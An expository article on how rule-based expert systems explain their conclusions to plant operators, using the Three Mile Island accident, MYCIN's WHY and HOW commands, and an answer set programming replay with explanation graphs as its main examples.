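# Explaining the Answers of Rule-Based Diagnostic Systems to Plant Operators

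## What operators ask and what a rule-based diagnostic system knows

A rule-based diagnostic system is a computer program that helps people run a complex installation such as a nuclear power plant. It stores a description of the plant as facts and if-then rules, reads the plant's sensors, and infers what has happened and what the operator could do. Some of these systems include an explanation module, which shows the operator the grounds for a conclusion. They belong to a family of programs called expert systems, which became prominent in medicine in the 1970s and which nuclear engineers took up early. *REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) described a system under development in Idaho for diagnosing and treating reactor accidents. Nelson compared a reactor's crew with a doctor, noting that a plant in normal operation needs little care, but that in an emergency a wrong diagnosis or improper treatment can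 have severe consequences.

An operator in an emergency wants to know why something has happened and what to do about it. During the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the operators had to work out both with little help from their instruments. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, more than 100 alarms went off early on, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

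*An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu et al., 2020) uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming, to replay the accident. It cites a US Department of Energy figure that attributes 80 percent of incidents at nuclear plants to human error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. In one example that bears directly on diagnostic systems, the panel showed the pressure and temperature of the reactor's cooling water, but no instrument indicated that the two readings together meant the water was turning to steam. The operators had to infer this themselves, and in the confusion none of them did.

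### The accident at Three Mile Island

The unit was a pressurised water reactor, the most common type. Water in the *primary loop* circulates through the reactor core and picks up heat, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In a steam generator, the heat passes to separate, lower-pressure water in the *secondary loop*, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. Condensate pumps and feedwater pumps then return the condensed water to the steam generator. If these pumps fail, *auxiliary feedwater* pumps take over, through lines with block valves that are normally open. A tank called the *pressurizer* controls the pressure in the primary loop. It has a *relief valve* that opens to release excess pressure, and a backup *block valve* that operators can close if the relief valve sticks open. *High-pressure injection*, an emergency system, pumps water into the primary loop when the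 pressure there falls too far.

The timeline below follows the one Hanna and colleagues compiled from the official investigations. It counts seconds from 4:00:36 a.m., when the plant was still running normally. In the industry, a machine "trips" when it shuts down.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The condensate pumps trip |
| 2 | The feedwater pumps and the turbine trip; the auxiliary feedwater pumps start |
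| 7 | The relief valve opens because of high pressure in the primary loop |
| 11 | The reactor trips; the pressure begins to fall, but the relief valve stays open |
| 122 | High-pressure injection starts automatically |
| 279 | Operators throttle the injection pumps |
| 499 and 500 | Operators open the auxiliary feedwater block valves on loops A and B |
| 4,402 and 6,036 | The primary pumps stop, first on loop A and then on loop B |
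| 8,521 | Operators close the relief valve's block valve |

The auxiliary feedwater pumps started as designed, but someone had left the block valves on their lines closed, so no water reached the steam generators for roughly the first eight minutes. Meanwhile, the relief valve, which had opened correctly, failed to close, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

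High-pressure injection could have made up the loss of coolant. The operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was rising and they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the injection alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. The plant had no instrument that showed whether water covered the core. Steam forming in the core was pushing up the level in the pressurizer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* recounts that the staff assumed a high level there meant the core was covered.

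The operators did not realize that the relief valve was open, largely because they took a light on the control panel to mean that it had closed. The light was wired to the solenoid, the electromagnet that works the valve, and showed only that the solenoid had lost power, which meant that the command to close had been sent. No instrument on the panel measured the valve's position directly.

People in the industry already understood this combination of symptoms. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. Little harm followed because the plant was running at 9 percent power and its block valve was closed after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also analysed this pattern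 more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. The warnings never became clear instructions to operators. Someone building a diagnostic system in 1978 could therefore have included the rule "if the level rises while the pressure falls, suspect an open relief valve", but only if they had consulted an engineer who knew about the pattern.

### Facts, rules and chaining

A *fact* is a statement that the system receives as true, for instance that the flow through a certain pump was zero at second 1. A *rule* is an if-then statement that lets the system conclude something from facts or from earlier conclusions. The facts and rules that describe a plant's components, connections, behaviour and permitted actions make up its *plant model*. Three rules are enough to show how such a system reasons:

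1. If the flow through a pump was above zero one second ago and is zero now, then the pump has tripped.
2. If a pump that supplies a steam generator has tripped, and the water level in that steam generator is below its minimum, then the secondary loop is short of water.
3. If a secondary loop is short of water, and there is no record of a recent attempt to open the auxiliary feedwater block valve on that loop, then recommend opening the valve.

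These rules are simplified from ones that Hanna and colleagues wrote for Three Mile Island. In the originals, the shortage of water leads to the conclusion that the valve is closed, which then leads to the advice.

Suppose the flow through condensate pump A reads 100 at second 0 and 0 at second 1, and the water level in the steam generator on the same loop is 20 centimetres, below the minimum of 30. A *forward chaining* system starts from these readings and applies whatever rules they satisfy. The two flow readings satisfy rule 1, so the system concludes that pump A has tripped. That conclusion and the low water level satisfy rule 2, so the system concludes that there is a shortage of water. If nobody has just tried the valve, the shortage satisfies rule 3, and the system recommends opening the valve.

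*Backward chaining* applies the same rules in reverse, from conclusion to facts. The system takes a possible conclusion as its goal, here the advice to open the valve, and looks for a rule that would produce it. Rule 3 produces this advice if the loop is short of water, so the shortage becomes the next goal. Rule 2 replaces that goal with two others, a tripped pump and a low water level, and rule 1 reduces the trip to a pair of flow readings. If a reading is missing, the program can request it from the user. Both methods reach the same advice from the same facts. Forward chaining is the natural choice when readings arrive every second without being requested, while backward chaining suits a consultation because the program requests only the data relevant to its current goal.

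Builders of these systems separate the *knowledge base*, which holds the rules and facts, from the *inference engine*, the program that applies them by chaining. The engine contains nothing specific to pumps or valves, so it could also run on a model of a refinery. Another component, the *explanation module*, depends on this separation. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) listed what the module needs: access to the rules and facts, an account of how the engine selects rules and what makes a rule fail, and a record of what the engine did in the case at hand. That record contains the *derivation*, the chain of rules and facts by which the system reached a conclusion. They observed that if the rules are well written, explaining a conclusion can be as simple as printing the rules behind it in English.

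The module's explanations can be no more reliable than the facts they are based on. If an engineer had connected the relief valve's light to such a system as the fact "relief valve closed", every rule about the valve's position would have used a false fact, and the module would have printed a coherent derivation for each wrong conclusion.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

Explaining a conclusion by reciting rules goes back to MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, write that it is generally considered the first expert system with a real explanation capability. The capability started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the group, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE,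 which displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, added a second command called HOW, and made the program keep a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each.

MYCIN worked by backward chaining, so each question it put to the physician served some goal. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply and separates the conditions already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the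 infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain. When the physician types HOW about the organism's use of oxygen, the program prints the rule it used to establish that condition. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

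This design let physicians see the program's reasoning clearly, but only for a narrow sense of "why". As Clancey (1983) explained in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the command meant "Why do you want this information?" The program answered by looking up the rule in which the current goal appeared and the goal that the rule served. Davis himself had pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense.

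An operator's "why" nearly always has one of those other meanings. At second 2, for example, an operator at Three Mile Island might ask why condensate pump A has tripped. MYCIN's WHY does not apply, because the program has not requested anything. HOW comes closer and would bring up rule 1 with the two flow readings. Those readings are a good reason to believe that the pump stopped, but they don't show what stopped it. The NRC summary attributes the loss of feedwater to "either a mechanical or electrical failure", and none of the three rules mentions either kind of failure.

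Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, distinguishes explaining an observation from explaining the reasoning behind a conclusion. If a dog comes in soaking wet, rain explains why it is wet, while an account of how someone inferred the rain explains their reasoning. Lacave and Diez make a similar division between explaining the evidence, as when a disease accounts for a patient's symptoms, and explaining the reasoning. They add that builders of rule-based systems do not usually count the first as explanation, because finding the disease is the system's main job. The literature on "explanation" in expert systems is therefore mostly about the reasoning. Operators also need an account of the reasoning to check a diagnosis before acting on it, but it is easy to give them a correct one when they wanted to know what broke.

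### Trace, justification and strategy

Researchers have long distinguished three types of explanation for a system's reasoning, and later experiments compared their effects on users. Southwick illustrates the three types with a car-diagnosis program that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine.

A *trace* lists the steps of the derivation, for example that the driver reported a spluttering engine and that a spluttering engine points to the filter. MYCIN's WHY and HOW both produce traces. In the plant example, a trace of the advice to open the valve would run back through the shortage of water and the tripped pump to the flow readings. Traces are easy to produce because they require only the rules and the record of the run, and many commercial expert-system tools offered small variations on them. Because a trace reproduces the rules as written, it includes the programmer's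 variable names and rules that exist only for housekeeping or speed, and a novice receives the same answer as the system's designer.

A *justification* gives the reason that a rule holds. In the car example, the reason is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Clancey's example was a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contained neither fact, so MYCIN could only repeat the prohibition. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that could give reasons because it stored chains of causes. When a user asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the prototype replied that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which leads to the stones. This kind of answer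 is close to what an operator means by "why". The prototype could also fill in the intermediate steps on request, and it adjusted the detail to the user's self-declared expertise on a scale of 1 to 10.

Justifications matter most when a rule is applied in a situation its writer did not foresee. The operators at Three Mile Island were following a rule that amounted to "if the pressurizer is filling up, reduce the injection". This rule assumes that a high level in the pressurizer means the whole primary loop is full of water. Once steam formed in the core, that was no longer true, and by following the rule the operators deprived the reactor of water it needed. A justification would have shown them the assumption, which somebody might then have questioned, whereas a trace would only have repeated the rule. Southwick proposes that an explanation is effective if it enables the user to act on the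 system's conclusion or to refute it.

Someone has to supply the extra knowledge, which is difficult. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. This knowledge should be easier to get for power plants than for patients, since engineers designed the pumps and valves and can describe the physics, but someone still has to write it down.

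A *strategy* explanation says why a system tackles a problem in a particular order. The car program checked the fuel system before the engine's other subsystems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. MYCIN could not give such explanations. It sensibly established that a patient had meningitis before considering whether the meningitis was bacterial, but this plan was present only in the order of the conditions inside its rules. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) worked on a successor, NEOMYCIN, which kept the plan in rules separate from the medical ones. They wanted it to explain why it asked about a patient's medications by stating both the immediate aim, to find out about penicillin, and the general policy of asking a broad question before a specific one.

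Strategy explanations suit a consultation, where the user answers a series of questions and wonders where they are leading. A system that applies all its rules to each new batch of sensor readings has less strategy to explain. An operator might still want to know which faults it checked for, because a list of conclusions doesn't show whether the system ruled out a stuck valve or has no rule about one.

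## Writing the plant model and turning sensor readings into facts

A diagnostic system can explain only what its plant model contains. Hanna and colleagues built their model from two reports on the accident, published in 1979 and 1980, and were surprised by how simple it was. It contains almost 146,000 facts, most of them sensor readings, and only 20 rules.

### Components, ranges and rules

The model starts with a list of 22 components, including the reactor and the primary pump on loop A. More facts sort the components into classes. For instance, the relief valve and its backup block valve belong to both the class of valves and the class of components on primary loop A. Classes keep the rules short because one rule can cover what all members of a class have in common. All valves open and close, all pumps have a flow rate, and all components on the same loop carry the same coolant.

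Other facts hold numbers. Some set limits, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100 for a percentage, or an upper bound of 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi) for the pressure in the primary loop. Others make up a steam table, which gives the *saturation pressure* of water at each temperature, the pressure below which it turns to steam. For example, `saturation(521,820)` means that water at 521 degrees Fahrenheit boils below 820 psi. Logic programmers call a single true-or-false statement like this an *atom*.

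Of the 20 rules, seven state when the system may recommend an action, such as opening a valve or changing the flow through a pump. Nine infer conditions that no instrument measures. The remaining four infer events from the resulting changes in the readings.

Under one of the nine rules for unmeasured conditions, there is steam in primary loop A if the loop's pressure is below the saturation pressure that the steam table lists for the inlet temperature at that time. At second 901, the pressure was 1,213 psi and the saturation pressure was 1,258 psi, so the system concluded that steam had formed, an inference that none of the operators made.

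The letters in this rule are placeholders. The solver, the program that works out what follows from the facts and rules, replaces them with values from the data. The rule for a tripped pump applies when a flow is above zero one second and zero the next. It has placeholders for the pump and the time, so it covers nine pump flows for the whole accident.

Hanna and colleagues say the program is simple because the accident record is complete. A system in a working control room would also need rules for predicting how an action would affect the plant. They had written such rules for an earlier version, but left them out of the replay because the record already contained the values that followed each action.

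### Sixteen variables, one minute at a time

The readings cover 16 variables, each with one value per second from second 0 to second 8,521. That makes 136,352 facts, more than 90% of the total.

Only seven of the variables take a range of measured values: the pressure in the primary loop, the water level in each steam generator, and the flow and inlet temperature on each side of the primary loop. Hanna and colleagues gave the other nine just two values, on and off, because they lacked data. These nine are the flows through the condensate, feedwater and auxiliary feedwater pumps on each loop, the flow of high-pressure injection, the reactor power and the turbine power. So when the flow through condensate pump A drops from 100 to 0 at second 1, those numbers stand for "on" and "off" rather than measured flows.

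The replay also used better data than the operators had. Rempe and Knudson's *TMI-2* (2013), a review of how the plant's sensors fared, describes instruments exposed to radiation, contamination, humidity, and high temperatures and pressures. Engineers later worked out which sensors had survived and which data they could trust, but a system running during the accident would have received the raw signals.

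Hindsight also influenced the choice of variables. Hanna and colleagues picked these 16 from the many that the plant recorded because they mattered in this accident and because data on others were lacking. The 16 do not include the water level in the pressurizer, which led the operators to cut the injection. Omitting it protected the system from the most misleading reading of the day, but also made it impossible to write the most useful warning rule, which would combine a rising level with a falling pressure. A real control room has hundreds of indicators, and a modeller working before an accident cannot know which 16 to keep.

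Hanna and colleagues used a script to feed the recorded readings to the system moment by moment, as a plant would. From second 60 onwards, the system reasons about a sliding window of 60 seconds. At second 901, for example, it considers the readings from seconds 842 to 901. This reduces the number of readings it considers at once from more than 136,000 to 960. On a four-processor computer, the system processed the 142 minutes of the accident in about 30 minutes, so it could have kept up with events.

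A one-minute window is long enough for the pump rule, which compares neighbouring seconds, but short for a leak that lasted over two hours. In the Finnish doctoral thesis *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge*, Huuskonen (1997) notes that many industrial processes respond with delays of hours or even days, and that operators would need to follow them over long periods to understand them. One prototype in the thesis used half an hour of stored data.

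Even the replay relied on facts from before its window. At second 1,201, the system's reasoning rests partly on condensate pump A having tripped at second 1, although the readings that showed the trip had left the window 19 minutes earlier. The system must have carried the conclusion forward, but Hanna and colleagues do not describe how. Any method for doing this also has to drop conclusions when they go out of date, for instance when someone restarts the pump.

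### Commands and their effects

The system receives a log of eight *attempted* actions along with the readings. An entry in this log means only that someone, or the plant's automatic controls, gave a command. The system has to find the action's effect in the readings before concluding that it took place.

This distinction matters for the relief valve, because the light on the control panel showed only that the command to close had been sent. An engineer who knew how the light was wired could enter its signal as "attempted to close" and let the rules infer the valve's actual position. The log contains an attempt to close the valve at second 11. The table compares all eight commands with the events the system inferred.

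| Second | Command in the log | Matching event inferred from the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Open the relief valve | None |
| 11 | Close the relief valve | None |
| 279 | Turn off the high-pressure injection pump | Pump tripped at second 278 |
| 499 | Open the auxiliary feedwater block valve, loop A | None |
| 500 | Open the auxiliary feedwater block valve, loop B | None |
| 4,402 | Turn off the primary pump, loop A | Pump tripped at second 4,403 |
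| 6,036 | Turn off the primary pump, loop B | Pump tripped at second 6,037 |
| 8,521 | Close the relief valve's block valve | None |

The list of inferred events does not show whether the relief valve closed, because it contains no valve movements at all. It leaves out the opening of the relief valve at second 7 and of the feedwater valves at seconds 499 and 500, all of which happened. If the relief valve had closed properly at second 11, the list would have looked the same. The lack of a closing to match the command therefore does not support Hanna and colleagues' argument that the system could detect that the valve had not closed.

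The better evidence is a separate conclusion, the atom "relief valve stuck open", in the system's output for second 18. Hanna and colleagues do not print the rule that produced it, but they point out that the pressure kept falling after the command. A simple rule based on this would conclude that the valve is stuck if the pressure is still falling some seconds after a command to close it. However, the reactor also tripped at second 11, and a trip alone lowers the pressure. The modeller would have to decide how fast and for how long the pressure must fall before the system reports a stuck valve. Thresholds that are too low would cause false reports after ordinary trips, and thresholds that are too high would delay the report of a real fault.

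### Valid reasoning from bad inputs

The auxiliary feedwater valves show what can go wrong when a model infers a position instead of measuring it. By second 2, the system had correctly concluded that both block valves were closed. It inferred this from a shortage of water, which it had inferred from a tripped pump and a low level in the steam generator. But the auxiliary pumps had started only in that same second, so hardly any water could have arrived even through open valves. The system would have reached the same conclusion if the valves had been open.

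Later output confirms this. The operators opened the valves at seconds 499 and 500, but at second 847 the system still listed both as closed because it detected a water shortage. At second 1,201 it recommended opening the valve on loop A again, even though Hanna and colleagues write that this advice stopped once the valve was open. They also mention that the control panels showed these valves' positions, so a modeller could have supplied them as facts.

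The result also depends on a threshold. If the minimum water level in the steam generator had been 15 centimetres instead of 30, the system would have found no shortage at second 1,201, when the level was 20 centimetres, and would have had no basis for inferring that the valve was closed.

The operators throttled the high-pressure injection, but an on-off variable cannot represent a reduced flow. In the data the flow goes to zero, so the system infers that the pump tripped. An operator who read this would think that the injection had stopped. The inferred trip also comes one second before the command that supposedly caused it, probably because of small differences between the sources for the readings and the log. If a modeller added the sensible rule that effects must follow commands, the system would fail to connect the trip to the command.

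In each of these cases the solver applied the rules correctly. A faulty sensor could cause the same kind of error. At second 901 the pressure was 45 psi below the saturation pressure, which rises by roughly 10 psi per degree Fahrenheit near that temperature. A thermometer reading five degrees too high could therefore make the system report steam in water that was not boiling. The explanation would show a temperature, a pressure, a correct entry from the steam table and a correct comparison, and nothing in it would suggest a problem. If the thermometer sent no reading, the steam rule would produce no conclusion, and the operator would see the same result as for a loop without steam.

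Sensor faults can also stay hidden for a long time. Huuskonen describes how an automatic control loop can compensate for a drifting sensor until the drift seriously affects the process. According to *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), a report on an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting, the safe operation of a plant depends mainly on the quality of its signals. The part of the system that turns signals into facts should check them.

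### Recording the reasons behind rules

Rules that produce the right diagnosis may not contain enough information to explain it. To apply the 30-centimetre minimum, for example, the system needs only the number, but an operator may want to know why the limit is 30 and whether it still applies after the reactor has shut down. The model does not contain this information because the person who chose the number did not record the reason.

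Explainable Expert Systems, a research project at the University of Southern California, tried to solve this problem by changing how people build such systems. In the project's final report, also titled *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris identifies two causes. Ordinary rules mix facts about the subject, problem-solving methods and definitions of terms, so an explanation made from them is confusing. The builder also derives each rule from more general knowledge without recording the steps, so the system cannot justify the rule.

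In the project's method, the builder writes down the general knowledge, and a program derives the specific actions from it. Paris illustrates this with an adviser for Lisp programmers. One of its recommendations is to replace the command `setq`, which stores a value, with a similar command, `setf`. A conventional expert system would contain that recommendation as a rule. The builder of this adviser instead supplied the general principle that, to improve a quality of a program, one should apply changes that improve that quality. The builder also supplied facts about Lisp, including that a change makes a program easier to maintain if the new command has a more general use than the old one, and that `setf` can store values in more kinds of places than `setq`.

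The deriving program starts from the goal of making the user's code easier to maintain. It finds the general principle and uses it to narrow the goal to applying changes that improve maintainability. It has no method for that, so it uses the facts to restate the goal as applying changes that replace a less general command with a more general one. It then splits this goal into one task for each such change, including the change from `setq` to `setf`. It records every step in a *design history*.

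The explanation module reads this history. When a user asks why they should make the replacement, the module answers that it serves the goal of making the program easier to maintain. If the user asks "Why?" again, the module explains that `setf` is the more general command. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve the program. Paris acknowledges that some Lisp programmers would disagree with the advice, and considers that a good reason to show the rationale, so that they can see what they disagree with.

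This method would store the Three Mile Island operators' rule about the pressurizer as a principle and a separate assumption. The principle is that the primary loop must not fill up, and the assumption is that the pressurizer's level shows how full the loop is. An engineer could then look for situations in which the assumption fails, such as steam in the core, and an explanation could include the assumption.

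The approach also makes a system easier to maintain. After correcting a fact, a builder can have the program derive the specific actions again instead of searching for every rule that depended on that fact. However, the project built only demonstration-size systems: the Lisp adviser, a prototype for diagnosing computer networks and another to assist heart specialists in intensive care. For a plant model, someone would have to write far more general knowledge. The IAEA report describes earlier systems that let plant staff enter their own rules about causes and effects. The engineers who did so became the kind of rule-writing specialists that the systems were meant to make unnecessary. The report attributes this to a complex rule language, elaborate quality checks and a poorly designed interface.

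### Drawing on several kinds of plant knowledge

Huuskonen started from the questions that plant staff ask and sorted the knowledge needed to answer them into three kinds. Factual knowledge covers what is in the plant and answers questions like "Where does this pipe go to?" Functional knowledge covers how things work, as in "Why does this flow decrease when I turn on the pump?" Strategic knowledge covers the purposes behind a design, as in "Why are there two pumps in parallel?" The Three Mile Island model has plenty of factual knowledge and a little functional knowledge, such as the rule about steam, but its rules do not record what any component is for.

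Huuskonen's thesis describes three prototypes that draw on different sources. VICE diagnosed vibration in turbine generators and other rotating machines for a Finnish power company. Its developers divided the reasoning into tasks that a vibration expert would recognise, and each task recorded a note whenever it reached a conclusion. If a user asks why a fault called oil whirl is possible, the explanation from the relevant task is that the machine has had similar problems before. Huuskonen chose to hide the individual rules as a compromise between too much detail and too little. Having to provide explanations also improved the system, because the developers had to break its reasoning into smaller, clearer steps. The users found the explanations useful, but nobody evaluated them thoroughly.

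Justifier explained the design of a power plant's feedwater system. Designers could attach a reason to each item, such as safety, cost or compliance with a standard. If a pump had no reason attached, the program checked the pump's system, then that system's function, then the goal the function served, until it found one. This works well for a pump with one purpose, but a valve that both adjusts a gas flow and isolates part of a circuit has two, and the program cannot easily determine which one the user means.

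The third prototype, Lepo, explained why a plant's automatic controls had switched something on or off. It used the controller's own code and logged signals, so nobody had to write a separate model that might differ from the real program. In the control program of a paper-winding machine with about 1,500 signals and internal values, nearly 90 percent of the outputs each depended on fewer than 80 of them, few enough for Lepo to search. Its explanations ended at the controller's inputs, but Huuskonen concedes that operators want to know what happened in the process, not which input changed an output. The thesis also rests on what Huuskonen calls an "optimistic assumption", that the models are accurate enough to explain, and it does not examine how wrong explanations would affect users' understanding of the plant.

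EXTRAS, a European project with industrial partners, combined different kinds of knowledge in one system. In *Explanation, training and decision support for process control*, Khan, Kwaan and colleagues describe how the system labels each piece of knowledge by type (equation, if-then association or step-by-step procedure) and by whether it applies to the whole plant, a subsystem or a single component. The labels help the explanation module find knowledge at the right level for a question.

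The project tested the method in a training system for power plant operators, connected to a full simulator of the plant. The plant has at least 900 procedures, some with up to 200 steps. The system compares each of the trainee's actions with the procedure's steps and explains any deviation. For alarms, it uses associations. For example, if the air supply to the generator's circuit breaker fails, it tells the trainee to check the air pressure and then the pressure of the insulating gas.

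Procedures and associations were enough to tell trainees what to do next. Khan and colleagues also wanted the method to handle questions such as "Why does it react like this in this scenario?" But the training system used no equations, and they left equations for later models for preparing higher-level explanations.

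## Answering "why did this happen?" by tracing the rules

When Hanna and colleagues' system reaches a conclusion, such as "condensate pump A tripped at second 1", it can draw a diagram linking that conclusion to the facts and earlier conclusions that support it. This *explanation graph* serves the same purpose as MYCIN's HOW command, but it is harder to produce because rules in ASP can depend on the absence of information as well as its presence.

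### Answer sets

The system advises opening a feedwater valve only if nobody has recently tried to. ASP expresses this condition with `not`, or *default negation*, which makes `not x` hold if nothing in the program supports `x`. This suits plant logs, which record only what people did. But it can create a problem when one conclusion depends on the absence of a second, which in turn depends on the absence of the first.

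The small program below has this problem. In it, pressure in the primary loop can fall either because the relief valve is open or just because the loop is cooling down after a reactor trip. The symbol `:-` means "if".

```
falling.
open :- falling, not cooling.
cooling :- falling, not open.
close_block :- open.
```

The first line is a fact. The last line recommends closing the block valve if the relief valve is open.

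Forward chaining can't determine what follows from these rules, because neither of the middle two can be applied first. ASP instead tests candidate sets of atoms. For each candidate, it deletes every rule that contains `not x` where `x` is in the candidate, then deletes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The result, called the *reduct*, contains no negation, so chaining from its facts gives one set of conclusions. If that set equals the candidate, the candidate is an *answer set*.

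| Candidate | Reduct | Conclusions from the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| falling, open, close_block | `falling.` `open :- falling.` `close_block :- open.` | falling, open, close_block | Yes |
| falling, cooling | `falling.` `cooling :- falling.` `close_block :- open.` | falling, cooling | Yes |
| falling, open, cooling, close_block | `falling.` `close_block :- open.` | falling | No |
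| falling | `falling.` `open :- falling.` `cooling :- falling.` `close_block :- open.` | all four atoms | No |

All other candidates fail too, so the program has exactly two answer sets. Each is a consistent account of the plant but can still be wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the valve was open and the reactor had also tripped, a combination that this program cannot represent.

The rules Hanna and colleagues print are simpler. Their only use of `not` is on the log of attempted actions, which consists of facts, so they have a single answer set at any moment.

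### Justifying one atom

MYCIN answered HOW questions from a record of the rules it had tried. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib, 2008) points out that the equivalent record from an answer set programming (ASP) solver would be much less useful. It would include all the failed attempts, and because the solver works on many atoms at once, the steps that matter for one atom would be scattered among the rest.

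An *off-line justification* is a graph, built after the solver has finished, that shows how the presence or absence of one atom follows from the rules, given the rest of the answer set. Every step in the graph applies a rule correctly, but the solver may have reached the result by another route. The graph is still suitable for checking a diagnosis because it is faithful to the plant model, which is what matters for that purpose.

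For an atom in the answer set, the graph links the atom to each condition of one rule that produces it and whose conditions all hold. An atom is absent only when every rule that could have produced it fails, so the graph links an absent atom to at least one failed condition from each of those rules.

The graphs in the replay use three kinds of link:

| Label | Line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| + | Solid | Connects two atoms that are both present or both absent. Also marks an atom as a fact, or an absent atom as one that no rule could produce |
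| − | Dashed | Connects a present atom and an absent one |
| ∘ | Dotted | Marks an absent atom as an assumption |

In the small program's first answer set, the graph for `close_block` has a solid link to `open`. That node has a solid link to the fact `falling` and a dashed link to the absent atom `cooling`. A dotted link marks the absence of `cooling` as an assumption. The program contains no evidence against ordinary cooling, so this account depends on assuming that cooling was not the explanation, and an operator about to close a valve would want to know that.

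Only atoms absent from the answer set can be assumptions. In the version Hanna and colleagues use, an assumption must also appear after a `not` somewhere in the program and belong to at least one other answer set, since otherwise there would be nothing to assume. Once the solver treats the chosen atoms as false, the rules must determine everything else in the answer set.

Pontelli and colleagues also ruled out circular support for atoms that are present, so "the valve is open because coolant is escaping, and coolant is escaping because the valve is open" would not count as a justification. They allowed circular support among absent atoms. If the only rule for each of two atoms requires the other, neither is derived, and each is absent because the other is.

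In principle, an operator can use the graph for an absent atom such as "valve stuck" to see why the system has not reported it. If the graph leads to failed conditions, the system has a rule about stuck valves, but the readings did not satisfy it. If it leads straight to the mark for "no rule", the model does not cover stuck valves.

### Building the graph

Trieu, Son and colleagues (2021), in *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications*, describe a program called exp(ASP) that builds these graphs, and report using it on the Three Mile Island system. In outline, the procedure is:

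1. Replace the placeholders in each rule with actual values, which turns one rule about pumps into a separate instance for each pump and each second. Declare the facts as external inputs while doing this, so that the solver does not simplify them away.
2. For each atom in the answer set, list the rule instances whose conditions all hold. For each absent atom, list the combinations of failed conditions that block every instance that could have produced it.
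3. Find the smallest sets of assumptions. Where several absences depend on each other in a circle, assume just enough of them to break it.
4. Start the graph with the atom in question. Choose one of its supports from step 2 and draw a link to each condition.
5. Do the same for each newly linked atom, until every path returns to an absent atom already in the graph or ends in a fact, an atom that no rule could produce, or an assumption.
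6. Discard the graph if any atom in the answer set depends on itself.
7. Return to steps 3 and 4 and make the other possible choices, which gives the remaining graphs.

A plant model needs the precaution in step 1 because the solver, clingo, normally removes conditions already established as true. Nearly everything in the replay follows directly from sensor readings, which are facts, so clingo would reduce "the pump tripped because its flow went from 100 to 0" to "the pump tripped". That is enough to solve the program, but it omits the cause needed for an explanation.

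### The pump and the steam

The rule for a tripped pump, slightly shortened, is:

```
it_happened(trip,P,T) :- pump(P), pump_flow(P,F,T-1), pump_flow(P,0,T), F>0.
```

For condensate pump A at second 1, the solver replaces `P` with the pump's name, `T` with 1 and `F` with 100. The resulting instance has three conditions: condensate pump A is a pump, its flow was 100 at second 0, and its flow was 0 at second 1. All three are facts, so the graph consists of the conclusion and solid links to these conditions. An operator can read it as "condensate pump A tripped at second 1 because its flow fell from 100 to 0".

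The graph for steam at second 901 has the same shape. It links the conclusion to the measured pressure of 1,213 psi and to the table's saturation pressure of 1,258 psi. The rule applies because the measured pressure is lower, but this comparison is not an atom, so it does not appear separately in the graph. The reader has to know that water boils when its pressure is below the saturation pressure. A nuclear operator knows this, but the graph would mean little to someone who doesn't.

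Both graphs are only one step deep and involve no absent atoms. They are useful because they pick out two or three relevant readings from the 960 in the system's window. The steam graph brings together the two readings that the Three Mile Island operators failed to combine. But for conclusions this simple, printing the rule with its values filled in would work just as well. The more elaborate definitions are necessary only for longer chains of reasoning.

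### Several graphs for one conclusion

The advice at second 1,201 to open the auxiliary feedwater block valve on loop A rests on a longer chain, from a tripped pump and a low water level to a shortage of water and then a closed valve. The tripped pump can be either the condensate pump or the feedwater pump, and both had tripped, so Hanna and colleagues show two graphs that differ only in the pump.

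Such alternatives multiply the number of possible graphs. A conclusion that depended on ten atoms, each with two independent supports, would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, graphs. The choice of assumptions can add more. In one of the examples from Trieu and colleagues, two absent atoms account for each other's absence, so it is enough to assume that either one is absent. The conclusion then has two graphs, and an atom that is part of the reasoning in one does not appear in the other.

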